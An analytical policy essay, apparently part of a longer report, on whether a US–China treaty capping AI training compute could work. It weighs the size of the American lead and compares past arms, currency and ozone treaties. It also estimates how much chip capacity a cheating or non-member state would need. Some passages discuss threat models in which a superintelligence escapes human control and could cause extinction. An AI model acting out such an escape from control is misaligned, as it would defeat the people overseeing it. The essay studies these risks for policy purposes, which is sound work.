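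Other reports measure the gap as a percentage difference in performance, with different results. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, whose figure fell from 9 per cent in May 2026 to 6 per cent in June, after averaging between 10 and 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent. Yet Tom's Hardware reported that on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many benchmarks, the leading American model scored 65 points and the leading Chinese model 47, which is 28 per cent lower.

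A gap in percentage points depends on the test. If most models score nearly full marks on an easy test, a large difference in ability may appear as a few points. A gap in months is easier to relate to a treaty, because it shows roughly how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present position at its recent speed. The meaning of either figure also depends on which models it compares. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January 2026, but that is not an estimate of the gap between the two countries.

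### What would a few months buy?

If China kept up its recent pace, the United States could stop for three months with a seven-month lead and still be four months ahead. If it stopped for seven months, the two would be level. If it slowed to half speed instead, it would keep some lead for 14 months. Scher and colleagues similarly estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. They also concede that their own treaty would give up the American technological lead. They think one-sided restraint would provide far too little time to solve the problem of controlling superintelligence, which might take decades.

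ChinaTalk questions whether China would keep up its pace, because Chinese developers make part of their progress by following American ones. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Followers can also buy training materials for much less a few months after the leaders do, and copy techniques that others have already shown to work. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates from scarce evidence that the leading American companies' much larger supply of compute would by itself give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation recovers about half of it.

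If this is right, slower American progress would also leave Chinese companies with less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that American limits on compute would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it, and that holding back finished models for safety tests might not reduce it at all. This weakens the claim that any one-sided slowdown would put China ahead, but it supports a slowdown more than a halt. If American progress stopped altogether, Chinese developers could use what they had already learned to catch up and could then move ahead, though more slowly.

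It is also unclear how large a lead the United States would want to keep. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. But Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, found that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough, and that their policies implied a larger one would always be better. If so, no lead would be large enough to allow a slowdown, and the United States would hold back only if China did too.

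### Is it a race to dominance or to suicide?

A lead of a few months matters a great deal if the first state to build superintelligence can use it to overpower every other. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage, comparable only with nuclear weapons. In Lawfare, Goldstein and Salib say that those racing hold a similar belief: the winner could gain unassailable military dominance, and the loser could be annihilated in a war. They think the race is misguided, but a government that held this belief, and expected to keep control of what it built, would find coming second intolerable.

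Katzke and Futerman reply that a lead would be decisive only if AI improved so suddenly that other states had no time to catch up, and if it also undermined their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If progress were gradual, a country seven months behind would probably remain a serious military power.

They add that the same conditions would make winning dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have reason to attack data centres before the project was finished. Sudden progress would leave little time to learn how to control the system. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system could use it to take over their own country. These arguments rely on the racers' own assumptions, so they have less force against someone who only wants the ordinary economic and military benefits of being ahead.

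Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI go much further in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call AI development "a race to suicide" because they think nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligence. They argue that a government that understood this would have no reason to cheat, since its own secret project would kill its leaders too. If a lone racer in the illustrative game had a 95 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, its expected payoff would be −90, even if the catastrophe counted as only −100. Mutual restraint would give it 70.

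Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a state might gamble on advanced AI if it expected a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance that everyone would die. Some leaders may believe those are the odds, which is one reason Yudkowsky and Soares still want monitoring and enforcement. They point out that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, because it knows a nuclear war would have no winners. But North Korea did build the weapons in defiance of other states, and an AI treaty would have to prevent states from building the technology at all.

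Many people who take the danger seriously think a catastrophe is far from certain. Scher and colleagues cite Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. If that were the risk when one state races alone, and a catastrophe meant a loss of 100, the low end of his range would produce a prisoner's dilemma, while the high end would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did.

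A state can also accept that AI might kill everyone and still decide to race. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of the superintelligence it is about to build. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers that outcome just as bad, so it goes ahead. A treaty that reduced the chance of China building one to 5 per cent would reverse the decision, even though the United States could still not be sure that China was complying.

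## What do earlier treaties show about cheating, refusal and exit?

A treaty can make a rival less likely to race only if treaties change what states do. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether they do, because the evidence is hard to interpret. Most states comply with most of the treaties they sign, but they may sign only treaties that require what they would have done anyway.

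The American legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued that states seldom break treaties on purpose. They attributed most violations to ambiguous text, a government's lack of means to comply, or social and economic changes beyond its control. They therefore recommended settling disputes, offering money and technical help, and making each state's conduct more visible to the others. They thought a high chance of discovery would deter even deliberate cheating, with or without sanctions, because a state would expect to gain less from it.

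Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that a high rate of compliance proves little. They compare treaties to a school orchestra's choice of music. An orchestra that rehearses less without making more mistakes may have switched to easier pieces. They argue that judging a treaty requires knowing its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

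In one example, two countries each start with a tariff of 100 per cent and agree to cut it by the same proportion. If one cheats, the other punishes it by raising its own tariff again for a number of periods. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut. But even a threat to end cooperation for ever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal.

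Cold war arms agreements partly fit this account. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of land-based missile launchers, but the United States was building none and the Soviet Union was allowed to finish those it had begun. SALT II, signed in 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. These agreements required little of either country, so they needed little enforcement.

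Enforcement of trade agreements grew stronger as the agreements demanded more of states. Under GATT, the main post-war trade agreement, a state could veto a ruling against itself, and members used sanctions only once. When governments agreed on much larger cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, which authorises retaliation unless every member objects. Downs and colleagues concede that a few later arms treaties made deep cuts with little enforcement, but they suspect that political change in the Soviet Union explains much of this.

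A compute cap that stopped the leading companies from training larger models would be a deep treaty, since companies in both the United States and China plan to use more compute. States have mostly complied with shallow treaties, which require little change in behavior, but that is little reason to expect them to comply with such a cap.

### Do treaties constrain states or select them?

Two papers published together in 2005 used data on currency rules to address this question. States that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty promise, among other things, to let residents obtain foreign currency for imports and other current transactions. The IMF does not directly reward signing. In 2000, Beth Simmons found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely than other states to restrict such payments.

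von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, went back to Simmons's data, which cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Signatories imposed restrictions in about 26 per cent of the yearly observations and non-signatories in about 76 per cent. But much of the change came before states signed. In roughly the last four years before signature, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent. The IMF usually urged a country to sign only after it had cut or removed its restrictions, so signing may have been a result of good behaviour and not its cause.

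She compares this with a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. Any later difference in their health could come from the drug or from whatever made them choose it. Researchers can adjust for things they can measure, such as a country's reserves, but not for a government's private commitment to open markets.

To get around this, von Stein built a model that predicts both whether a state signs and whether it imposes restrictions. Some states sign more readily than their measured features predict. If those states also comply better than predicted, an unmeasured factor probably explains both. She found this pattern among signatories and concluded that the legal commitment itself does little to constrain states.

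Simmons and Hopkins (2005) answered in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. Ratification is politically difficult, so mostly governments that intend to comply will ratify. Once they have, they have more reason to keep their word when circumstances tempt them to break it. States may also reform because they plan to sign, in which case the treaty caused some of the improvement that came before signing.

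They also dispute the statistics. Von Stein's method reduces the estimated effect from 27 percentage points to 13, but they attribute most of the drop to modelling choices other than her correction for hidden factors, such as how she allowed for time. With those choices held fixed, the correction lowered the estimate only from about 14 points to 10 for countries that had imposed restrictions in the past year.

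Their own test paired countries that signed with similar countries that did not. They searched 1,634 six-year stretches of non-signatories' histories for matches to 66 signatories, and found between 42 and 47. In the year after signing, signatories were about 24 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, with a wide 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 43 points. The researchers could match countries only on what they could measure, so the test does not rule out von Stein's explanation.

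By the smallest of these estimates, a country that had gone a year without restrictions had a 24 per cent chance of restoring them if it had not signed, and an 11 per cent chance if it had. Treaties probably both attract countries that would have complied anyway and constrain those that sign. But the case for constraint is weaker for AI, because a government that secretly trains a powerful model might hope to gain an advantage over everyone else, whereas one that breaks a promise about currency mostly damages its own standing with investors.

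### Which treaties have worked?

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) compared treaties across many fields. Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that his team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. Mathieu Poirier, a team member, told Nautilus that about 82 of these gave enough detail for a combined analysis, which covered 53 treaties.

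Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects that states intended. The study found no significant benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. In those five fields, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only one of the four design features examined that was associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

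Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, conclude that treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they include enforcement. This weakens Chayes and Chayes's argument for relying on transparency, but it may matter less for AI inspections. Transparency in human rights treaties often means a government's report on itself, which is much weaker evidence than a chip count by foreign inspectors.

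The team also found that treaties did better when fewer countries negotiated them. Poirier said the best results came with fewer than about five countries, and suggested that small groups may already think alike or find it easier to hold each other to account. An AI treaty that began with the United States and China would involve few enough countries, but those two do not think alike.

When studies find no effect, the treaty may have done nothing or may not have been studied well, and Poirier and Hoffman say some treaties have had too little rigorous study. Selection is also a problem. They report that the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour, and they suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit. Washington Monthly describes an article in which the political scientist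 Yonatan Lupu argues that selection probably explains similar findings about other human rights treaties. He estimates the preferences of states with a method that scholars of Congress use to place legislators on a political scale.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Lupu later took this approach to the NPT, the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. They found that states that had ratified the treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after accounting for how inclined each state was to join. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of members and non-members because it addresses the objection that only states with no interest in the bomb signed. It still depends on how well the estimates of that inclination reflect what each government privately wanted.

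### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention best fits the critics' description of a treaty that constrains only the states that comply. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and was destroying its stocks when the convention opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union ran much of its secret programme inside Biopreparat, an organisation disguised as a civilian drug and vaccine business.

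In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States said the next year that it suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention but could not prove it, and the Soviet weapons programme continued for another decade. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain and described the work. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

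The United States held back, but it had decided to do so before there was a treaty, partly because its nuclear arsenal made germ weapons unnecessary. It is harder to say what the Soviet Union gained. It built a large capacity to make germ weapons but never used them in a war, and American nuclear weapons still deterred it.

The convention's lack of inspectors explains much of the delay. Inspection would also have been hard, because a plant that grows bacteria for weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. Finke notes that the United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of violating the convention, and that Russia accuses the United States. According to Finke, no party has ever used its right to withdraw, and a state that can cheat without much risk has little reason to do so.

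### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors from each side visited the other's bases and watched a missile factory around the clock. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. In 1996 Downs and colleagues counted this among the deeper arms agreements.

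The right to inspect ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided. American officials said Russia began flight-testing a forbidden cruise missile in 2008. The United States accused Russia publicly in 2014, and by early 2017 was saying that Russia had deployed the missile. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. Russia denied that the missile exceeded the limit, and said an American missile-defence site in Romania broke the treaty.

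The United States therefore went without such missiles for about 11 years after the alleged tests began, and for five years after it accused Russia. Detection took up to six of those years. The rest of the delay was political, as the United States pressed Russia to return to compliance and some allies wanted to save the treaty. The military disadvantage was limited because the treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships and aircraft, which the United States had in large numbers.

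China also gained, without breaking any rule, because it had never joined the treaty. It built a large force of missiles in the banned range while the United States could not deploy any, and American officials gave this as one reason for leaving. A two-country treaty on AI could have the same problem if a third country became a serious competitor.

Even so, the treaty kept an entire class of weapons out of both arsenals for about two decades, and judging it only by how it ended would overlook most of what it did.

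### Has the nuclear treaty failed?

The Free Beacon calls the NPT's record the main argument against a similar treaty for AI. It says there were five recognised nuclear states when the treaty came into force, and four more have since acquired the bomb. It adds that more may follow, because most South Koreans want nuclear weapons and Japanese politicians openly discuss what part such weapons might play in defending Japan.

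Finke notes that Israel probably had nuclear weapons before states signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India and Pakistan tested theirs later, but they had never joined the treaty, so they did not violate it. Of the roughly 190 states that joined, only North Korea left and built nuclear weapons.

The more important comparison is with the number of nuclear states there would have been without the treaty. Nobody can observe that number, but fears at the time give a rough idea. In 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. In 2026 there were nine. But Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and had reason to stress the danger, so the difference between his figures and the actual number is a poor measure of what the treaty achieved.

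Some of the nuclear restraint had causes other than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Free Beacon argues that most American allies did not build nuclear weapons because they trusted the United States to defend them. South Africa dismantled six bombs before it joined the treaty in 1991, and Argentina and Brazil ended their nuclear rivalry before joining later in the decade. These three look like the states in von Stein's data that reformed their currency policies before signing.

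South Korea and Taiwan are harder to classify. Both worked towards a bomb in the 1970s, and both stopped mainly under American pressure. The treaty added to that pressure by making a weapons programme a breach of a promise and by bringing inspectors into Taiwan's laboratories. American protection and the treaty seem to have reinforced each other, so it is hard to say how much either would have done alone. The critics' explanation may therefore be largely right, but it does not show that the treaty was useless. An AI treaty would have less of this support, because the United States has no protection to offer China.

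India's case shows that the penalty for refusing to join a treaty may be small. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after their nuclear tests in 1998 and had lifted most of them by the end of 2001. In 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to trade with India, although it was still outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The exporters had good commercial and strategic reasons for agreeing, but other states could see that a large enough country can refuse to join and eventually have its penalties lifted.

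### North Korea and Iran

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992. Within months, they caught discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, then reversed the decision before the notice period ended. A deal with the United States froze its reactor in 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the treaty for good in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, about 14 years after inspectors first found the discrepancies.

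Other countries failed to stop North Korea after its cheating was detected. An attack on the reactor could have started a war in which North Korean artillery shelled Seoul, and China did not want the regime to collapse. MIRI cites the severe sanctions that followed as an example of how countries could treat a state that develops dangerous AI. The sanctions punished North Korea, but it kept its weapons and built more.

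Iran stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2002 an opposition group revealed a secret enrichment site at Natanz, and inspectors later reported that Iran had concealed nuclear activities for about 18 years. Iran says its programme is peaceful. Other states have since tried to restrain the programme with sanctions, a negotiated limit, sabotage and, in June 2025, air strikes by Israel and the United States. MIRI treats the sabotage as a second precedent for AI. More than 20 years after the discovery, Iran was not known to have a bomb, but that result took repeated force as well as a treaty.

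In both cases, other states had years to respond because making enough nuclear material takes a long time. The value of a warning depends on how much time it leaves to act, and governments do not always use that time well.

### Japan's departure from the naval treaties

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the main naval powers limited their fleets, with Britain, the United States and Japan accepting battleship fleets in the ratio 5:5:3. Finke finds the treaty relevant to AI because it set numerical limits, such as caps on ships' displacement and gun calibre, for technology that nobody had yet developed.

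States misreported the tonnage of their ships, even though tonnage is the kind of clear measure that critics say AI lacks. Downs and colleagues cite historians who found that the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent, as did an Italian cruiser. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons when the limit for such conversions was 33,000, though the United States claimed that another clause allowed the extra weight. The historian Robert Kaufman found that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and that domestic politics prevented an effective response to those it knew about or suspected.

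Downs and colleagues also mention the battleship *Yamato*, which was 95 per cent heavier than announced. But Japan began building it in 1937, after the limits had lapsed, so it shows what a state can hide once it has left a treaty.

Japan resented its lower ratio and left the treaty legally, giving the required two years' notice in December 1934. By then it had gained something from cheating, but the United States had given away much of its own advantage because Congress for years did not pay for all the ships the treaty allowed. In March 1934, nine months before Japan gave notice, Congress passed a law to build up to the limits.

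American industry could build ships much faster than Japan's, so the limits had protected Japan from a race it would probably have lost. During the Second World War, American shipyards outbuilt Japan's many times over. A leading state that leaves a treaty late can catch up if it still has the factories, workers and time.

Cautious democracies also leave treaties. As Finke recounts, the United States withdrew in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered protection against terrorists and rogue states. The United States has also twice given notice that it would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change. These exits count against the idea that democracies stay bound by treaties while other states act freely.

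### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, destroy the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its parties to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments turned the cut into a complete phase-out, with more time for developing countries.

The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying outside it. Its parties banned CFC imports from non-parties from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. A country that refused to join would lose suppliers and export markets unless it could show that it met the limits anyway. China did not join until 1991 and India until 1992, after richer parties had agreed to help pay for the switch to other chemicals. The protocol now has 198 parties, so almost no country remains outside it. The trade bans and the funding came at about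 the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

Downs and colleagues doubted that the Montreal Protocol changed much. They cite economists who found that it mostly formalized cuts polluters were already willing to make, and they add that most of the reductions came before ratification. That may be fair to the first few years, when a few rich countries did most of the cutting and chemical companies were developing profitable substitutes. It is a less convincing account of the complete phase-out that nearly every country later accepted.

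The protocol also survived large-scale cheating. It required countries to stop making CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018 scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that global emissions of the gas had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Investigators then found Chinese foam factories using it, and a study of air samples traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government closed illegal plants, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

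The cheats in this case were companies, which gained a cheaper raw material for roughly six years at the expense of law-abiding competitors. Beijing had little to gain by protecting the companies that cheated. But the result also depended on the fact that gas released anywhere mixes into air that foreign scientists can sample, so the cheating could be detected without sending inspectors into China.

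### How far do these cases apply to AI?

Finke argues that AI combines the dangers that several of these treaties addressed. Like nuclear and biological weapons, it may threaten human survival, and like pollution, it comes with economic benefits that a state would have to give up. Those benefits make a cap on AI harder to keep than a ban on biological weapons, which most armies thought they could do without. CFC makers could sell another chemical, but a company barred from training a larger model has no obvious substitute.

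As with biological weapons, AI work for permitted and forbidden purposes can look alike from outside. A data centre releases no gas from which foreign scientists could work out what its chips are computing, and AI has no equivalent of a nuclear test or missile flight that would reveal a violation. But training a frontier model takes far more equipment than a germ laboratory needs, so an AI treaty could use some of the supply controls that have slowed nuclear programmes.

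AI also moves much faster. It took about six years to expose the new CFC-11 emissions, and up to six to accuse Russia over its missile. With an American lead of around seven months, a delay that long would be disastrous for a state that complied. The ozone negotiators could start in 1985 with an agreement that required mostly research and cooperation. Finke thinks an AI agreement would need restrictions from the beginning, because AI improves much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

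How much a single failure matters depends on the harm it could do. Most countries have lived with North Korea's bomb because other states can deter it. If a forbidden AI project would mainly give its owner military or commercial advantages, a treaty that kept all but a few countries from trying might be well worth having. MIRI wants AI treaty membership at least as wide as the NPT's, but it also believes one reckless project outside the treaty could cause human extinction. If that is right, the NPT's record of three new nuclear states in about 55 years would not be good enough, which is why MIRI's plan includes sabotage and, in extreme cases, destroying hardware.

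The nuclear case suggests that governments will accept intrusive checks if they are frightened enough. Kennedy reportedly said after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that the chance of nuclear war had been at least one in three. According to Finke, states later accepted unprecedented international nuclear inspections because they strongly believed in that danger. Yet in 1963 Washington and Moscow still could not agree on inspections for a complete test ban. The inspections that states accepted under the NPT also fell mainly on countries without nuclear weapons, while an AI treaty would have to open the data centres of the two strongest powers to inspection.

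## Could a state outside the treaty, or one cheating on it, get enough computing power?

Supply controls have slowed some nuclear programmes because only a few countries sell the equipment. AI chips also come from very few suppliers, so treaty members could try to keep them from states that refuse to join. How well this would work depends mainly on whether China joins, because it has its own chip industry and already holds more AI chips than any country except the United States.

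### Who makes AI chips?

American companies design most AI chips. Nvidia's chips account for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates nearly all the chips in only a couple of plants, as MIRI notes. It relies on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the designs onto silicon.

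The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, dominate this market. A country that wants to make leading AI chips needs every one of these steps, so a coalition could deny it new chips by controlling any one of them.

China is trying to build the whole chip supply chain at home. Huawei designs the chips, SMIC fabricates them and CXMT makes memory. American export controls keep the best lithography machines out of China, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese substitutes until after 2030. Until then, SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area.

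Memory is an even tighter limit now. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's output will be equivalent to 23 million. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half use a slower kind, and the rest use foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei might make the equivalent of about a million H100s a year by 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output.

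### Where are the chips now?

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where chips end up. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so if the same shares apply, those other countries have about 3 million.

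Estimates of China's compute differ a good deal. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up bought, smuggled, domestically made and rented chips and got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A companion ChinaTalk article reached almost the same figure by working back from the amount of work Chinese AI systems do. This agreement is fairly weak confirmation, because the second estimate assumed that only a fifth of China's chips are busy at any time, and a slightly different assumption would have changed the total by hundreds of thousands.

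The Institute for Progress has a higher estimate of 4.6 million H100-equivalents now and 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian news article. About 65 per cent of the 2027 total would be American-designed chips. A Chinese engineer quoted in Global Times' *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026) says China has 21 per cent of global computing capacity and the United States has 46 per cent, but his measure seems to cover much more than AI chips.

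Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total computing power. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Court cases and news reports allege nearly 300,000. The rest of the estimate depends on how much smuggling went undetected, and the researchers think investigators may have caught anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent of smuggled chips. A separate calculation, based on the number of dealers in China and their sales, gives a similar total with a similarly wide range.

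Legal chip sales to China have changed with American policy. China had bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier rules, before Washington began requiring a licence for H20 sales in April 2025. In January 2026, Washington reopened a legal route for sales of the more powerful H200, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Sellers must show that American customers won't go short, and the chips must pass independent testing in the United States. Later that year, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reported that shipments had stalled. Washington still allowed some H200 sales under licence in November, according to VOA, but it is unclear how many chips have arrived.

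Chinese companies can also rent chips that never enter China. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in data centres in Singapore and Malaysia, according to a Financial Times report cited in Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 rented chips made up about a fifth of China's compute and a third of what it could use to train the most advanced models, the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s.

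That month the United States tried to restrict rentals. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). ChinaTalk calls the rule a landmark but doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it. The rule doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States, and it exempts chips that only rank or recommend content.

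### How much compute would a violation take?

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and unmonitored clusters of more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and inspectors would monitor them, partly to check that they used only approved methods. Smaller runs would need no permission.

The ban would cover training on the scale of models that companies already give away, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

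A training run uses only part of a chip's full speed. At 40 per cent utilisation, an H100 completes about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days. A thousand chips would finish it in 29 days, while 16 would need about five years, compared with two at full speed.

A non-party with a thousand chips could therefore exceed the treaty's limit in a month. A Chinese company could do so in 38 days with the 760 H100s it can rent abroad without triggering the American licence rule. Denying chips to non-parties cannot realistically hold them to the limit that members accept, though it can keep them from much larger training runs, since 10^26 FLOP would take a thousand chips almost eight years.

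### What if China stays out?

If China refused to join, the members could deny it foreign chips, foreign memory and rented compute, much as American export controls try to do now. China would still have its existing chips and could make more. The Institute for Progress puts China's computing power at 4.6 million H100-equivalents. If a tenth of that were used for one training run, the run would reach 10^27 FLOP, the highest cap that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, in about two months. If China lost the million or so H100-equivalents that it rents, a run using a tenth of the remainder would still take less than three months.

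The chips Huawei is making in 2026 could in theory do the same run in 33 days, but that calculation leaves out the difficulty of training on them. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, it couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia's. Huawei's software may improve as more Chinese developers use it.

American analysts usually compare Huawei's output with Nvidia's. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will make only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI compute as the United States in 2026. The estimate is a good guide to how far China would trail if the United States kept building. But if a treaty capped American training, China would need only enough chips to exceed the cap, which it already has.

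China's position could also improve considerably. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That year's output would be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but about as much AI compute as Stanford HAI counted in the whole world. The critics are therefore largely right about a treaty without China, because denying China chips would slow it down but not keep it below the cap.

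### What if China joins?

A treaty that included China, the United States and its close allies would cover every country able to make leading AI chips. MIRI thinks it would then be virtually impossible for anyone else to produce them. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so an outsider's stock would gradually become less useful. An outsider with 5,000 H100s would need about 19 months to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, if nothing broke down and nobody interfered.

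The roughly 3 million H100-equivalents in other countries are a bigger problem. Many of them probably belong to American companies or serve Chinese customers, so the two governments would have some influence over how they are used. But the chips are in places such as Malaysia, and a host government that refused to join might seize them or keep inspectors out. The coalition would have to bring these countries into the treaty, or remove the chips before it took effect.

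Denying chips to a member that cheats is much harder, because it already has them. If China concealed 1 per cent of its 4.6 million H100-equivalents, it could perform 10^26 FLOP in about nine weeks. Based on Epoch AI's figures for each country's share of compute, the United States has roughly seven times as much, so it could do the same in about nine days by hiding the same fraction. On chips alone, the United States would therefore have more capacity to cheat, though this leaves aside whether inspectors or intelligence agencies would notice.

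For this reason, Scher and colleagues reject the idea of monitoring only new chips and waiting for the old ones to become a small part of the total. The danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world's stock. Smuggled chips are harder to count because honest trade records don't show them. The Chinese government may not know where they all are, but it would have a reason to look for them if it joined the treaty. Selling chips that the United States has restricted isn't illegal in China today, but as a member China would have to register them and stop the unrecorded trade.

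### How long would the limits last?

The five-year figure for 16 chips holds only if algorithms don't improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that now takes 10^24 FLOP would need a 27th as much after three years, and 16 chips could produce it in about 67 days. If the requirement fell sixfold a year, they would need about 8 days.

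| Compute the ability needs today | Chips | Time today | After 3 years at threefold | After 3 years at sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 16 | 5 years | 67 days | 8 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | 29 days | 1 day | 3 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 16 | 495 years | 18 years | 2.3 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,000 | 8 years | 107 days | 13 days |

Even sixfold is towards the low end of the range Barnett reports, which goes up to sixtyfold. At sixtyfold, 16 chips would need only a month after one year, and about 12 minutes after three. Such a rate seems unlikely to last, but the range shows how uncertain the treaty's useful life would be.

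These calculations also assume that small clusters benefit as much as large ones and that research continues at its old pace. Researchers test new algorithms by training models, so a shortage of chips would probably slow them down. MIRI thinks a rogue state with little compute would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage.

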